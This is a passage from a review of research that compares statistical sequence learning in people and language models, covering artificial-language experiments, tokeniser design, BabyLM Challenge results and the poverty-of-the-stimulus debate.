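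Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained 100 tiny models, each with one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token. The models first learned that the next token came from Q, a set of 40 tokens, then which half of Q it belonged to and finally which quarter. Partway through training, the models ranked all the Q tokens above everything else but mixed the quarters together, so some continuations that had never occurred scored higher than ones that had. The researchers conclude that models learn the most abstract, "global" statistics first.

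This result doesn't contradict the finding that models begin with the frequencies of single tokens, because "global" here refers to broad categories of tokens. A model must already use the previous token to know that a Q token follows a P token, so the experiment mostly shows how models refine their pair statistics. All 160 tokens in the four main categories were equally common, so these models could learn little from single-token frequencies.

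The surprisal at each stage also makes the order less surprising:

| What the model knows about the next token | Equally likely tokens | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 170 | 7.4 |
| It belongs to Q | 40 | 5.3 |
| It belongs to the right half of Q | 20 | 4.3 |
| It belongs to the right quarter of Q | 10 | 3.3 |

The first step saves about 2 bits and each later one saves 1, so learning the broad category first brings the largest improvement. Both findings fit a general tendency to learn patterns with many examples before patterns with fewer.

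One of the study's measures exaggerates the contrast. The researchers added up the probability a model gave to all of Q, to the correct half and to the correct quarter. The total for Q can never be lower than the total for one of its parts, so the curves could not have appeared in the opposite order. The mixed rankings and the size of the gap between the curves are better evidence. The researchers also say they are certain that large language models cannot learn to assemble word pieces into words before they learn grammar. This claim goes far beyond what models with four numbers per token can show, especially since real word pieces differ enormously in frequency.

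The second study, *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can learn which tokens tend to accompany a whole pattern. Some sequences contained the pattern BAA and a token from category M among random tokens, while others contained ABA and a token from category N. Both patterns have two As and one B, so M and N occurred alongside the same tokens. Unlike in next-token prediction, the models filled in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides.

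The models learned to tell M from N, but could not do so in a control language where both accompanied ABA, even after 15 times as much training. According to the abstract, models consistently learn a pattern before its context, but the detailed results show that they began to learn the context as soon as they detected the pattern, although they usually mastered the pattern first. This fits the broad order from simple to complex statistics, but without the sharp stages that Edelman and colleagues saw.

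Wang, Chen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that learned patterns become new units, much as chunking theories propose for people. But ordinary transitional probabilities are a simpler clue that could help a model separate the two categories, because in this design M comes directly before a B about one time in ten and N never does. The models also completed patterns correctly in a test that excluded sequences with M directly before BAA, which required them to combine M with the order of A and B. However, a model could learn such a three-way link without storing BAA as a unit.

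## Do people and language models respond alike to the same sequences?

Transformers can calculate transitional probabilities from their context, and in many experiments people behave as if they do too. The two may still respond differently to the same sequences. Researchers have seldom tested people and models side by side, and more often run a model on a task from an earlier human study and compare its answers with the published scores.

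### Applying a rule or remembering the answer

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and many small two-layer transformers on the same task. People saw a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits, with another picture in the centre. During training, a copy of the central picture always appeared in the ring, and the correct answer was the digit three places clockwise from that copy.

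The participants had to discover this from feedback after each trial, so the experiment did not test statistical learning in the strict sense. They could succeed by memorising which digit went with each picture, which corresponds to in-weights learning. They could also find the three-places rule and apply it to the ring in front of them, which corresponds to in-context learning.

People received no feedback during the tests. They could work out the answer only from the rule when every picture was new, and only from memory when the central picture was familiar but the ring contained only new ones. Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. Four groups of 30 people trained with different amounts of repetition, and the table shows the groups with the least and the most.

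| Training | Learner | New pictures (rule) | Familiar pictures (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All pictures equally common | Transformers | 100% | about 10% |
| One picture in 92% of trials | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| One picture in 92% of trials | Transformers | about 10% | nearly 100% |

People and transformers switched from applying the rule to relying on memory at about the same degree of repetition, and the result held in 120 new participants. Aslin and Saffran describe something similar in infants, who generalise a pattern more broadly after hearing many different examples than after hearing a few.

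The similarity is less surprising given the design of the most repetitive condition, in which someone who memorised a single digit would have been right in 92% of training trials and had little reason to look for a rule. The trade-off also did not appear in every kind of network. Feed-forward and recurrent networks mastered the training task too, but they failed with new pictures even after varied training.

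When half the trials came from a varied set and half from a repetitive one, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both strategies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then sorted such a mixture into blocks to test whether order mattered. Both their preprint, *Do humans learn like transformer networks?*, and the published paper report that only people benefit from an ordered curriculum.

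The results suggest only that starting with repetitive examples makes the rule harder to find. People who began with varied examples did better with new pictures than people who began with repetitive ones, and equally well with familiar pictures. However, they did not differ reliably from groups whose blocks alternated, so there is no good evidence that starting with variety is better than alternating. On a combined measure of both strategies, the p-value for the difference between the varied-first and repetitive-first groups was 0.036, but the Bayes factor was 0.97, meaning the data were about as probable without a difference as with one.

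Training order affected transformers too. They lost the first strategy while learning the second, whichever came first, and kept both only when training mixed the two.

In a last experiment, the researchers studied how people applied the rule by blurring the display and letting 40 people reveal small parts of it with the mouse. On tests with new pictures, those who had trained on varied examples usually found the matching picture and then moved to the digit three places on. The transformers used an induction head, which also combines a search for a match with a link between each picture and its digit. But the task is almost impossible to solve without both steps, so finding them in both people and transformers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The transformers also linked every picture in the ring to its digit at once, whereas people linked only the one they needed.

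### A speech model hears the syllable stream

The closest counterpart to the infant experiments uses a model that takes sound as input. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025), in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, ran the 1996 syllable task on wav2vec2, a network that learns by filling in hidden stretches of a recording. They first trained it on 900 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds in equal parts. Wav2vec2 contains a transformer but is not a language model, because it does not read text or predict the next token.

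They then froze its parameters and played it random syllables, then four three-syllable words in random order, then random syllables again. To measure surprise, they hid one syllable at a time and tested how well the model could pick out the missing sound from a set of alternatives. After a few repetitions of each word, surprise fell for the second and third syllables but stayed high for the first, which nothing in the stream predicted. Surprise rose again when the researchers inserted a nonword or a part-word.

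The model responded to the same contrasts as the eight-month-olds, though the researchers did not run a new infant experiment. As in the 1996 infant study, the part-words occurred less often than the words, so the result does not show that the model used conditional probability.

Its training complicates the comparison with infants. Models trained only on speech failed, even with 951 hours of it, while those trained only on music or only on environmental sounds succeeded. Orhan and colleagues suggest that speech rarely repeats itself exactly, so training on it does little to make a network detect repetitions. In the samples they analysed, sequences of musical notes were much more repetitive than sequences of speech sounds. This fits the finding that induction heads do not form in language models when too little of the training text contains repeated pairs.

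The model also processes sound differently from a person. It normally uses sound from after the hidden stretch as well as before it, so the researchers had to block its access to the later sound. It keeps an exact record of up to about 20 seconds of sound, and it stopped detecting structure when silences longer than 0.2 seconds separated the sounds.

*Statistical Learning in Speech* (2021) describes an earlier network that was given the streams from both the 1996 and the 1998 infant studies. The network is based on the biology of the brain and predicts the next tenth of a second of sound. Its predictions followed the transitional probabilities. No published study appears to have given these streams to a large language model, or to both people and a language model of any kind.

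### Artificial languages for chatbots

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three other artificial-language experiments for two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, and compared the models' answers with published human results. The first experiment used nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. People saw pictures with short sentences, while the models read English paragraphs that contained the nouns. Both were then asked to give plurals for six new nouns.

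| | Use of *-ka*: 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | Use of *-ka*: 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the training material | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used *-ka* roughly as often as they had encountered it. Children used it for nearly all new nouns when most of the nouns they knew were regular, and rarely when most were not. Use of *-ka* by gpt-4o also dropped sharply between the two conditions, which resembles the children's pattern more than the adults', but gpt-4o used *-ka* much less than the children did.

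Ma and Xu treat 15 runs of each model per condition as 15 participants. The runs used only three paragraph orders, with five runs each, and gpt-4o ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers. gpt-4o's runs with the same order should have been almost identical, so the statistical tests make its results look more certain than they are.

In the second experiment, people and models had similar scores but behaved differently. Each sentence had two phrases, each a marker word followed by a content word, and each marker went with only one class of content words. After 24 examples, people and models judged 96 new sentences, half of them ungrammatical. People quickly learned the word order but had trouble learning which marker went with which class. They improved during the test, especially when the markers were very common.

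Neither GPT-4o nor o3-mini improved or benefited from common markers. GPT-4o rejected every ungrammatical sentence but accepted only about 60% of the grammatical ones, so about 80% of its answers were correct. O3-mini rejected almost everything, and some of its explanations included the claim that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than people overall, and Ma and Xu classify it as similar to people in the condition with less common markers. But it made different errors from people, who mainly had trouble rejecting sentences with the wrong pairings.

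In the third experiment, people and models judged strings of letters produced by an easier or a harder set of rules and received feedback. People judged 480 strings and the models 120. All improved with practice and did better with the easier rules. Almost any successful learner would show both effects, so they are weak evidence for the close alignment that Ma and Xu see.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, and nobody seems to have run the same three tests on a newer one. These results are therefore weak evidence of what current chatbots would do.

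### Can models tell frequencies from transitions?

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took up the central question of the 1998 infant experiment, but without human participants. They gave language models records of rock–paper–scissors games between simulated players. Some players chose each move at random with fixed probabilities. Others followed a rule that depended on earlier moves, usually the opponent's last one.

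In rock-paper-scissors, how often a player makes each move may not be enough to identify the player's strategy. If the opponent plays rock half the time, a player who always copies the opponent's last move will play rock as often as one who picks it at random half the time. Distinguishing them requires looking at how each move relates to the previous round.

Seven model configurations had to identify each player's strategy from a list. On average, all seven were worse at identifying players who followed a rule than players who chose at random, and the difference was reliable for every model except GPT-5. Accuracy mostly fell as the records grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, although a simple statistical program identified every player correctly at all lengths.

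The researchers also had four models continue the games. In 282 cases where a model had chosen the wrong strategy, 62% of its simulated players still had move frequencies close to the correct ones. Comparing frequencies alone would have missed most of these errors.

One mistake in a long continuation can lead to more, so the researchers also supplied the true history and asked for only the next move. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

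| Model | Correct next moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 52.5% |

The two strongest models could therefore use the transitions fairly well, although counting each one would have given the right answer every time after each case had appeared once. In a final one-player task, performance fell further when the next move depended on longer histories of up to eight moves, even when the prompt stated the rules.

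This is consistent with the near-perfect estimates made by small transformers trained only on such sequences. Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to name strategies and write out moves, and a network's internal predictions can be better than its answers to such requests. The study also does not show that people would do better, and they might well struggle to name a strategy after reading 1,000 rounds.

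### New verbs and new word orders

People can also use a new word in a type of sentence where they have never heard it. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested this with an invented verb, *blorked*. Participants first learned which nouns could be its subject or object in active sentences, such as "The … has always blorked the …". They then had to place the same nouns in passive sentences, such as "The … has always been blorked by the …".

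In the first experiment, the grammatical subjects were white things and the objects were red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. In the second, buildings "blorked" vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as *shelter*. Forty people in each experiment did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones (Bayes factors of 16 and 5 in favour of no difference). All six kinds of language model tested, including GPT-2, BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, did reliably worse with passives.

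A third experiment tested only models, using sentences in which people "blorked" drinks, so the models could treat *blorked* like *drink* or *sip*. Several models now succeeded with passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that people can apply a relation between sentence forms without giving the verb a meaning, whereas these models need a familiar verb to imitate.

The human result applies to successful learners, because the researchers excluded 16 of 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough. The exclusions are reasonable, since people can't transfer what they haven't learned. A larger difference between the people and the models is that the people practised on passives of ordinary verbs beforehand and saw more of them during the test. Those sentences could have reminded people how passives work, while the models' extra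 training contained only active sentences with *blorked*.

The models were also small or old. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted the models' parameters instead of giving them examples in context. The models' failure is therefore little evidence for Wilson and Frank's suggestion that people's ability may rest partly on a biological endowment for language.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, found a closer match between people and models by controlling the models' training data. In artificial-language experiments, people who have learned only phrases with one modifier, like "two dogs" or "these dogs", tend to put the number closer to the noun when they combine the modifiers, as in "these two dogs". The researchers trained models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia after splitting up every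 noun phrase that had more than one such modifier.

The models still preferred the usual order in 70 to 76% of 150 test items. But their preference was strongest when words like *these* were combined with numbers and weakest when they were combined with adjectives, the combination that typically produces the strongest preference in people.

One explanation for the human preference is that learners place the word most closely associated with a noun nearest to it. Adjectives have higher mutual information with their nouns than numbers do, and numbers have higher mutual information than words like *these*. The models' training text had the same ranking, but it did not explain their choices, so models can share the human preference even when this explanation does not apply to them.

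### Event boundaries and paired tokens

*Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2025) reports that when GPT-3 marked the boundaries between events in stories, its boundaries correlated with those that people marked. On average, GPT-3's boundaries were closer to the human consensus than an individual person's were.

GPT-3's agreement with the consensus does not mean that it perceives events better than people do. Most people will differ somewhat from the consensus because averaging removes individual quirks, just as pooling key presses in the bottle-video experiment removed many mistakes. GPT-3 had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which paragraph breaks and phrases such as "the next morning" often mark a new event. Its agreement makes it useful for annotating stories but does not show that it finds boundaries through prediction errors,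 as event segmentation theory proposes for people. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3 with newer models.

In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of tokens, x y x y x y, and measured how similar a model's internal states for x and y were before and after the repetitions. Six open models from 2023 or 2024, with one to nine billion parameters, learned to predict y after x with 90 to 100% accuracy. In two of them, accuracy later fell as the repetitions continued.

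In the models, pairs of representations that were moderately similar at the start became less similar. An earlier brain-imaging study had found the same for pairs of pictures in the dentate gyrus, part of the human hippocampus. The parallel is interesting because nobody designed the models to show it. Several theories predict that learning changes such representations, but they disagree about whether it makes them more or less similar.

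This result may have a different cause, however. Kolling and colleagues measured the last layer, which directly determines the next-token prediction. In the sequence x y x y, the state after x has to favour y and the state after y has to favour x, so learning to predict could itself push the two states apart. Each sequence also contained only one pair, so the task did not require the model to distinguish conditional probability from frequency.

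### What can matching behaviour show?

When a model gives the same answers as people, its training data and learning procedure were enough to produce them. Such a match can refute a claim that some behaviour requires built-in knowledge of language. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) propose using a model's predictions to estimate how much of people's behaviour the distribution of words alone could explain.

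*The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* found that language models, like people, rely on sentence structure to learn what verbs mean. As the paper points out, the models could still have learned from that structure differently, so a match between models and people does not show that they learn in the same way.

How much researchers can learn from a match between people and models also depends on the test. A predictor that uses only the previous syllable and one that uses the previous two both prefer words to part-words, as adults do, so that test cannot distinguish them. A test with phantom words can distinguish them, because only the second predictor rejects phantom words. Adults showed no clear preference in the original phantom-word experiments and a moderate preference for words in the French replications, so a transformer that used two syllables of context would reject phantom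 words far more consistently than people do. Comparisons are therefore most informative when the candidate predictors would give different answers, and when researchers compare the size of each effect as well as its direction.

Another problem is that a language model could favour words such as *pabiku* and *golabu* because they appeared in its training text, which probably includes many papers about them. Ma and Xu reused the invented nouns of the original study, so they could not rule this out. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing new syllables and swapping which sequences serve as words. Repeating a test with several invented words also helps. Wilson and Frank tried ten other verb forms, and some models that had failed with *blorked* in the third experiment succeeded with a different verb.

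Written syllables also differ from heard ones. A language model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, might split *pabikutibudo* into *pab*, *iku*, *tib* and *udo*. The model would then receive four elements instead of six syllables, with different transitional probabilities. Putting a space after every syllable would help keep them separate, but spaces in ordinary text mark word boundaries, which the learner is supposed to find.

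Models that read one speech sound at a time avoid the tokeniser. *BabyLM's First Words* (2025) used such models to look for word boundaries where the next sound became hard to predict. The paper does not claim to simulate how children learn, and it acknowledges the limits of representing speech as a string of symbols. A child has to recognise the same sound in different voices and at different speeds, whereas the model receives an identical symbol each time.

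## What can machine sequence learning take from the human findings?

Language models already learn transitional probabilities, so engineers can learn little about this basic statistic from the human findings. The findings may be more useful for deciding how to divide text into tokens, whether a model should forget, and how much text a model needs.

### Choosing the units

Engineers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary is full, so it ranks pairs by joint probability. WordPiece, the method behind the language model BERT, is usually described as dividing by the frequencies of the parts:

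score = count(XY) ÷ (count(X) × count(Y))

This puts pairs in the same order as mutual information. The two rules choose differently in the stream from the 1998 infant study, if each syllable is a token at the start:

| Pair | Position | Count | Counts of the two syllables | WordPiece score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da ro | inside a frequent word | 90 | 90 and 90 | 0.011 |
| pa bi | inside a rare word | 45 | 45 and 45 | 0.022 |
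| tu da | across a boundary | 45 | 90 and 90 | 0.006 |

Byte-pair encoding first merges *da ro* or one of the equally common pairs in *golatu* and *daropi*, while WordPiece first merges *pa bi* or another pair from a rare word. Once byte-pair encoding has assembled *golatu* and *daropi*, the pair *golatu daropi* has a count of 45, the same as *pa bi*, so it may join those two words before it has assembled *pabiku*. WordPiece assembles all four words before it joins any of them together.

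The infants also distinguished *pabiku* from the equally frequent *tudaro*, which fits the WordPiece rule better. That result alone is a poor reason to prefer the rule, because it gives the highest possible score to a pair that occurs only once if neither of its parts occurs anywhere else. Swingley met this problem when he used mutual information alone on real speech. A tokeniser also has a different purpose, which is to produce units that help a model predict text, and these need not be words.

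Some newer systems split text into units where prediction becomes difficult. *BabyLM's First Words* describes one, the Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024. A small model first predicts every byte, and a new unit begins where its uncertainty about the next byte passes a fixed limit or rises sharply. Harris's 1955 procedure put boundaries in much the same places, using speakers' answers instead of a model.

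### Words from phonemes

*BabyLM's First Words* tested how well such boundaries match real words. The researchers trained small transformers on phonemic transcripts of speech to children in 31 languages, removing the boundaries between words but keeping those between utterances. They looked for word boundaries using four signals from the models' predictions. Three measured how hard the next phoneme was to predict, and the fourth was the probability that the utterance would end at that point. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so a model that has learned how utterances end will also assign a higher probability to an ending after many words within an utterance.

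In every language, the trained models found boundaries better than untrained ones. The utterance-ending signal worked best in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models, and in 12 of the 17 languages with enough text for the next size up. This fits the evidence that infants use the edges of phrases, and suggests that prediction difficulty isn't always the best cue a predictive model can provide.

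The scores are harder to interpret. Random boundaries are more often right when words are short, so untrained models scored 55 out of 100 in Cantonese but only 20 in Quechua. For each language, the researchers also reported the best of 12 combinations of signal and cutting rule. They needed the correct boundaries to identify the best combination, so a child would not know which one to use.

Models trained on about 180,000 words did nearly as well as those trained on more. A child who hears 3 to 7 million words a year hears 180,000 in ten days to three weeks. But the training settings imply that the models went through the text more than a hundred times.

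The researchers then built two tokenisers that each used one of these signals, rather than frequency, to choose which pairs to merge. One merged the most predictable pairs, and the other merged the pairs that an utterance boundary was least likely to separate. They used three tests to compare language models trained on 100 million words of phonemic text without word boundaries. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence, such as "The dogs bark", a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs barks". BabySLM has a similar grammar test and another that pairs real words with made-up ones. Guessing would score 50% on all three.

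| Pairs the tokeniser merges | BLiMP | BabySLM grammar | BabySLM words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent (byte-pair encoding) | 71.7% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| Most predictable | 72.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Least likely to be split by an utterance boundary | 72.6% | 85.6% | 84.4% |

The one-point gains on BLiMP could easily be due to chance, since the comparison seems to involve one model per tokeniser. The much larger gains in recognising words are good evidence that cues from infant research can improve tokenisers for unsegmented speech sounds, but ordinary English text has spaces, which already mark most word boundaries.

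### Learning the units during training

Children build their vocabulary as they learn a language, rather than starting with a fixed one. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) built models that also learn their units during training. Meyer entered them in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words.

A four-letter word such as *dogs* can be divided in eight ways, including *dog-s*, *do-gs* and *d-o-g-s*. Meyer's models calculate the probability of each division and add them up:

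P(*dogs*) = P(*dog-s*) + P(*do-gs*) + P(*d-o-g-s*) + …

Training raises this total, so divisions that help predict the text get more weight. The models receive the spaces between words, so they only have to divide each word into pieces of up to five characters.

With 100 million words of training text, the version that predicts the next piece scored 78.2% on BLiMP, compared with 74.7% for a standard GPT-2 model. With 10 million words, the scores were 68.8% and 65.2%. However, its average over six tests was less than one point higher than GPT-2's in both cases. A second version, which fills in hidden words, beat its fixed-tokeniser counterpart by more than four points on average with 100 million words, but had no advantage with 10 million. It also took about five times as much computing time.

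The learned pieces only partly matched morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The models split *playing* into *play-ing*, but *jumping* into *jumpi-ng*. They also scored lower than the standard models on the competition's tests of human likeness. Learning the units can therefore help a model predict text without making its units or its behaviour more humanlike.

### Does forgetting help?

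In 1990 Elissa Newport, one of the three researchers who ran the 1996 studies, proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can hold less in memory. This idea became known as the "less is more" hypothesis. A child who retains only small pieces of an utterance has fewer combinations to consider when working out what each piece does.

Jeffrey Elman tested a similar idea in 1993 with his simple recurrent network. The network had trouble learning sentences with embedded clauses, but it succeeded when he began with simple sentences, or when he limited its memory at first and gradually extended it. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this result did not hold up well. In 1999 Rohde and Plaut used more realistic artificial languages and found that starting small had no benefit and that withholding complex sentences could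 even hinder learning.

A transformer has no such limit, because it can attend to any token in its context equally well, however far back it is. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, changed this by multiplying every attention weight by a number that shrinks with distance. A token d places back keeps its full weight if d is less than E, the length of a short buffer. Beyond the buffer, the share it keeps is

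retention = 1 − ((d − E + 1) ÷ (n − E))^(1 ÷ (2.718 × α))

where n is the length of the context and α sets how fast memory fades. If the context is 256 tokens, the buffer is 10 and α is 2, a token 10 places back keeps 64% of its weight, one 50 places back keeps 28%, and one 200 places back keeps 5%. In the idealised induction head described earlier, recent matches would therefore count for more than old ones, much as in the running estimates that Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene proposed for people.

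The researchers trained small transformers on the BabyLM text. They compared each model with fading memory to one without it that had the same starting parameters and saw the text in the same order. When memory began to fade immediately, the models predicted text slightly worse and made many spelling errors. The researchers then added the buffer, based on people's brief, nearly perfect memory for what they have just heard. With a buffer of ten tokens, or about seven words, the models predicted text better than those without fading memory. BLiMP scores rose by 1.0 percentage point with 10 million words of training text and by 2.3 points with 100 million.

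These gains are small. Even with 100 million words, the models gave the correct next token only about 2% more probability on average. But the improvement was consistent across pairs of models and also appeared in the larger text, which the researchers had not used to choose the buffer.

Thamma and Heilbron suggest that fading helps because most grammatical links are between nearby words, so a model that favours nearby words has less to learn from the data. They expect the advantage to disappear once a model has billions of words to learn this from. That is plausible, but in their experiment the advantage grew when the training text was ten times as long. The other popular explanation is that forgetting exact words forces a learner to store more abstract patterns, and the BLiMP gains fit both explanations.

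Thamma and Heilbron found that language models with a fading, more human memory predicted people's reading times worse than models without it. People generally read surprising words more slowly, so researchers can test how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times. The data came from 181 people who pressed a button to see each word and from 10 people whose eye movements were recorded. The models with fading memory did worse on both data sets, whether they had trained on 10 million words or 100 million. If fading memory had made the models learn more like people, it should also have made their predictions more human.

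Very large models also predict reading times worse than smaller ones, possibly because they predict rare words better than people can. That explanation did not fit here, because although the errors were concentrated on rare words, the models with fading memory did not systematically underestimate how long people take to read them. In two other studies, favouring recent words improved reading-time predictions. De Varda and Marelli (2024) added this preference after training and tuned it to the reading times, while Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) let it vary between attention heads. The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of forgetting.

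The same may be true of the word-segmentation models. Frank and colleagues' Bayesian model matched people better when it forgot words from its vocabulary, whereas these transformers lost access to earlier parts of the current text. "Limited memory" can mean either, but evidence that one helps does not show that the other does.

### Training on as many words as a child hears

Children and language models differ most in how much language they receive. Wilcox and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 7 million words a year, or up to 100 million by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on up to 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Many developers keep the details of their training text secret, so comparable figures aren't available for most of the leading models of 2026.

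The BabyLM Challenge began in 2023 to find out how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child receives. The table shows BLiMP scores for two winning models, Meyer's next-piece model and a standard GPT-2. The organisers have changed the test procedure over the years, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 65% | 75% |
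| Meyer's model (2026) | 69% | 78% |
| ELC-BERT (winner, 2023) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (winner, 2024) | 81% | 86% |

Individual people score nearly 90% on this test. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on far more text, scored 84%. On this test, a suitable design therefore makes up for a lot of missing data, and ten times as much text raises the best models' scores by only five points.

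The winners had advantages that children lack, however. ELC-BERT was trained on more than 450 passes through the larger text, or 45 billion words in total. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with 20 passes, its scores fell only slightly, so most of that repetition was unnecessary. GPT-BERT's training text included Cosmopedia, which a larger language model wrote, so some of what GPT-BERT learned came indirectly from a model trained on far more data. Both winners also learned by filling in hidden words using the words on either side, although GPT-BERT was trained on next-token prediction too.

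Since 2025, entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have been allowed at most ten passes through the training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 models from 15 participants. None of the new entries in the 100-million-word category beat a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the new rules. Changes to the training task or the network helped most. Ordering the text from easy to hard was a popular strategy, but it again did not produce the best models.

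*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new category in the 2026 challenge for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) presents a French model that scored 85.97% on a BLiMP-like test of Quebec French. The paper compares this with a score of 80.75% on English BLiMP in the 100-million-word category, although scores on different sentences in different languages aren't directly comparable.

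Small training texts may also limit in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably perform tasks from instructions or examples in the prompt, and pointed to earlier evidence that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But with the settings of the organisers' GPT-2 model, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that they form after about 35 million tokens, less than one pass through the larger text. If the formula holds for this text, the models have induction heads but lack something else that these tasks require.

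### What do language models show about children?

Most theories in 1996 relied on the view that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn knowledge, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yes/no questions are a standard example. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second *is* and says "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Simpler questions, such as "Is the dog hungry?", fit equally well with a rule that moves the first *is*, but that rule would turn the sentence about the barking dog into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

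Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2023) take large language models as evidence that much of grammar can be learned from input. Nobody gives these models grammatical rules, yet they produce grammatical text. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples of language alone, even if that learner doesn't resemble a child.

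The poverty of the stimulus argument is usually about how much evidence a child receives, so the difference in data between children and language models matters. Suppose a revealing kind of sentence occurs once in 10 million words. A child hears it about ten times by the age of 12, while a model trained on 15 trillion words gets 1.5 million examples. Children might need an inborn preference to draw the right conclusion from ten examples, even if a model can draw it from 1.5 million without one. Wilcox and colleagues therefore hold that language models can refute the argument only if they are trained on no more examples of a construction than children hear.

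BabyLM models come much closer to meeting that condition, but researchers disagree about the results. Wilcox and colleagues divided the BLiMP tests by whether they bear on the debate, and found that the 2023 models did about equally well on both groups. They conclude that neural networks can learn hard constructions from a human amount of data, though not yet by a plausibly human method.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical, based on more specific tests. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of constructions from the debate. Such models scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. In another study, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children followed the wrong rule for yes/no questions more closely than the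 right one.

The specific tests are more relevant because they include the rare sentences that distinguish the competing rules. But they mostly used GPT-2 and similar next-word predictors, which also do worse than the competition winners on BLiMP, so a better-designed model might pass. Bazin and colleagues therefore say that the results neither refute the argument nor show that inborn grammatical knowledge is necessary.

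Bazin and colleagues also found that training on speech to children gave no consistent advantage over training on other text. For example, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from either source had the same BLiMP score. They take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. The result could also arise because transcripts omit the intonation, gestures and shared attention that may make such speech useful to a child.

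In 2025, Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues stressed the role of interaction. A child can point at something, ask for it and see whether the adult understood, and adults adjust what they say in response. If a child learns as much from one well-timed reply as from thousands of overheard sentences, interaction could explain why children need so little data, even if they have no inborn grammar. On this view, a model trained only on text lacks an important source of information, so its need for more text is weak evidence about what children are born with.

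Attempts to give models something like interaction have had little success so far. One category of the 2025 challenge let models learn from a larger model's feedback. The best entry averaged 54.4% on the language tests, barely above the 54.1% of the organisers' interactive model and well below the 63.0% of the best model trained on text alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that a model trained only on dialogue did worse than the organisers' interactive model on almost every test.

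These experiments hardly test the claim about children. A model that reads other people's conversations doesn't take part in them. The winning interactive model wrote story endings, and a teacher model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. It had no needs to express and no surroundings to talk about. A closer test would need recordings of what children see, hear and do at home, and of how adults respond. Wilcox and colleagues note that existing recordings are several orders of magnitude smaller than what one child experiences.
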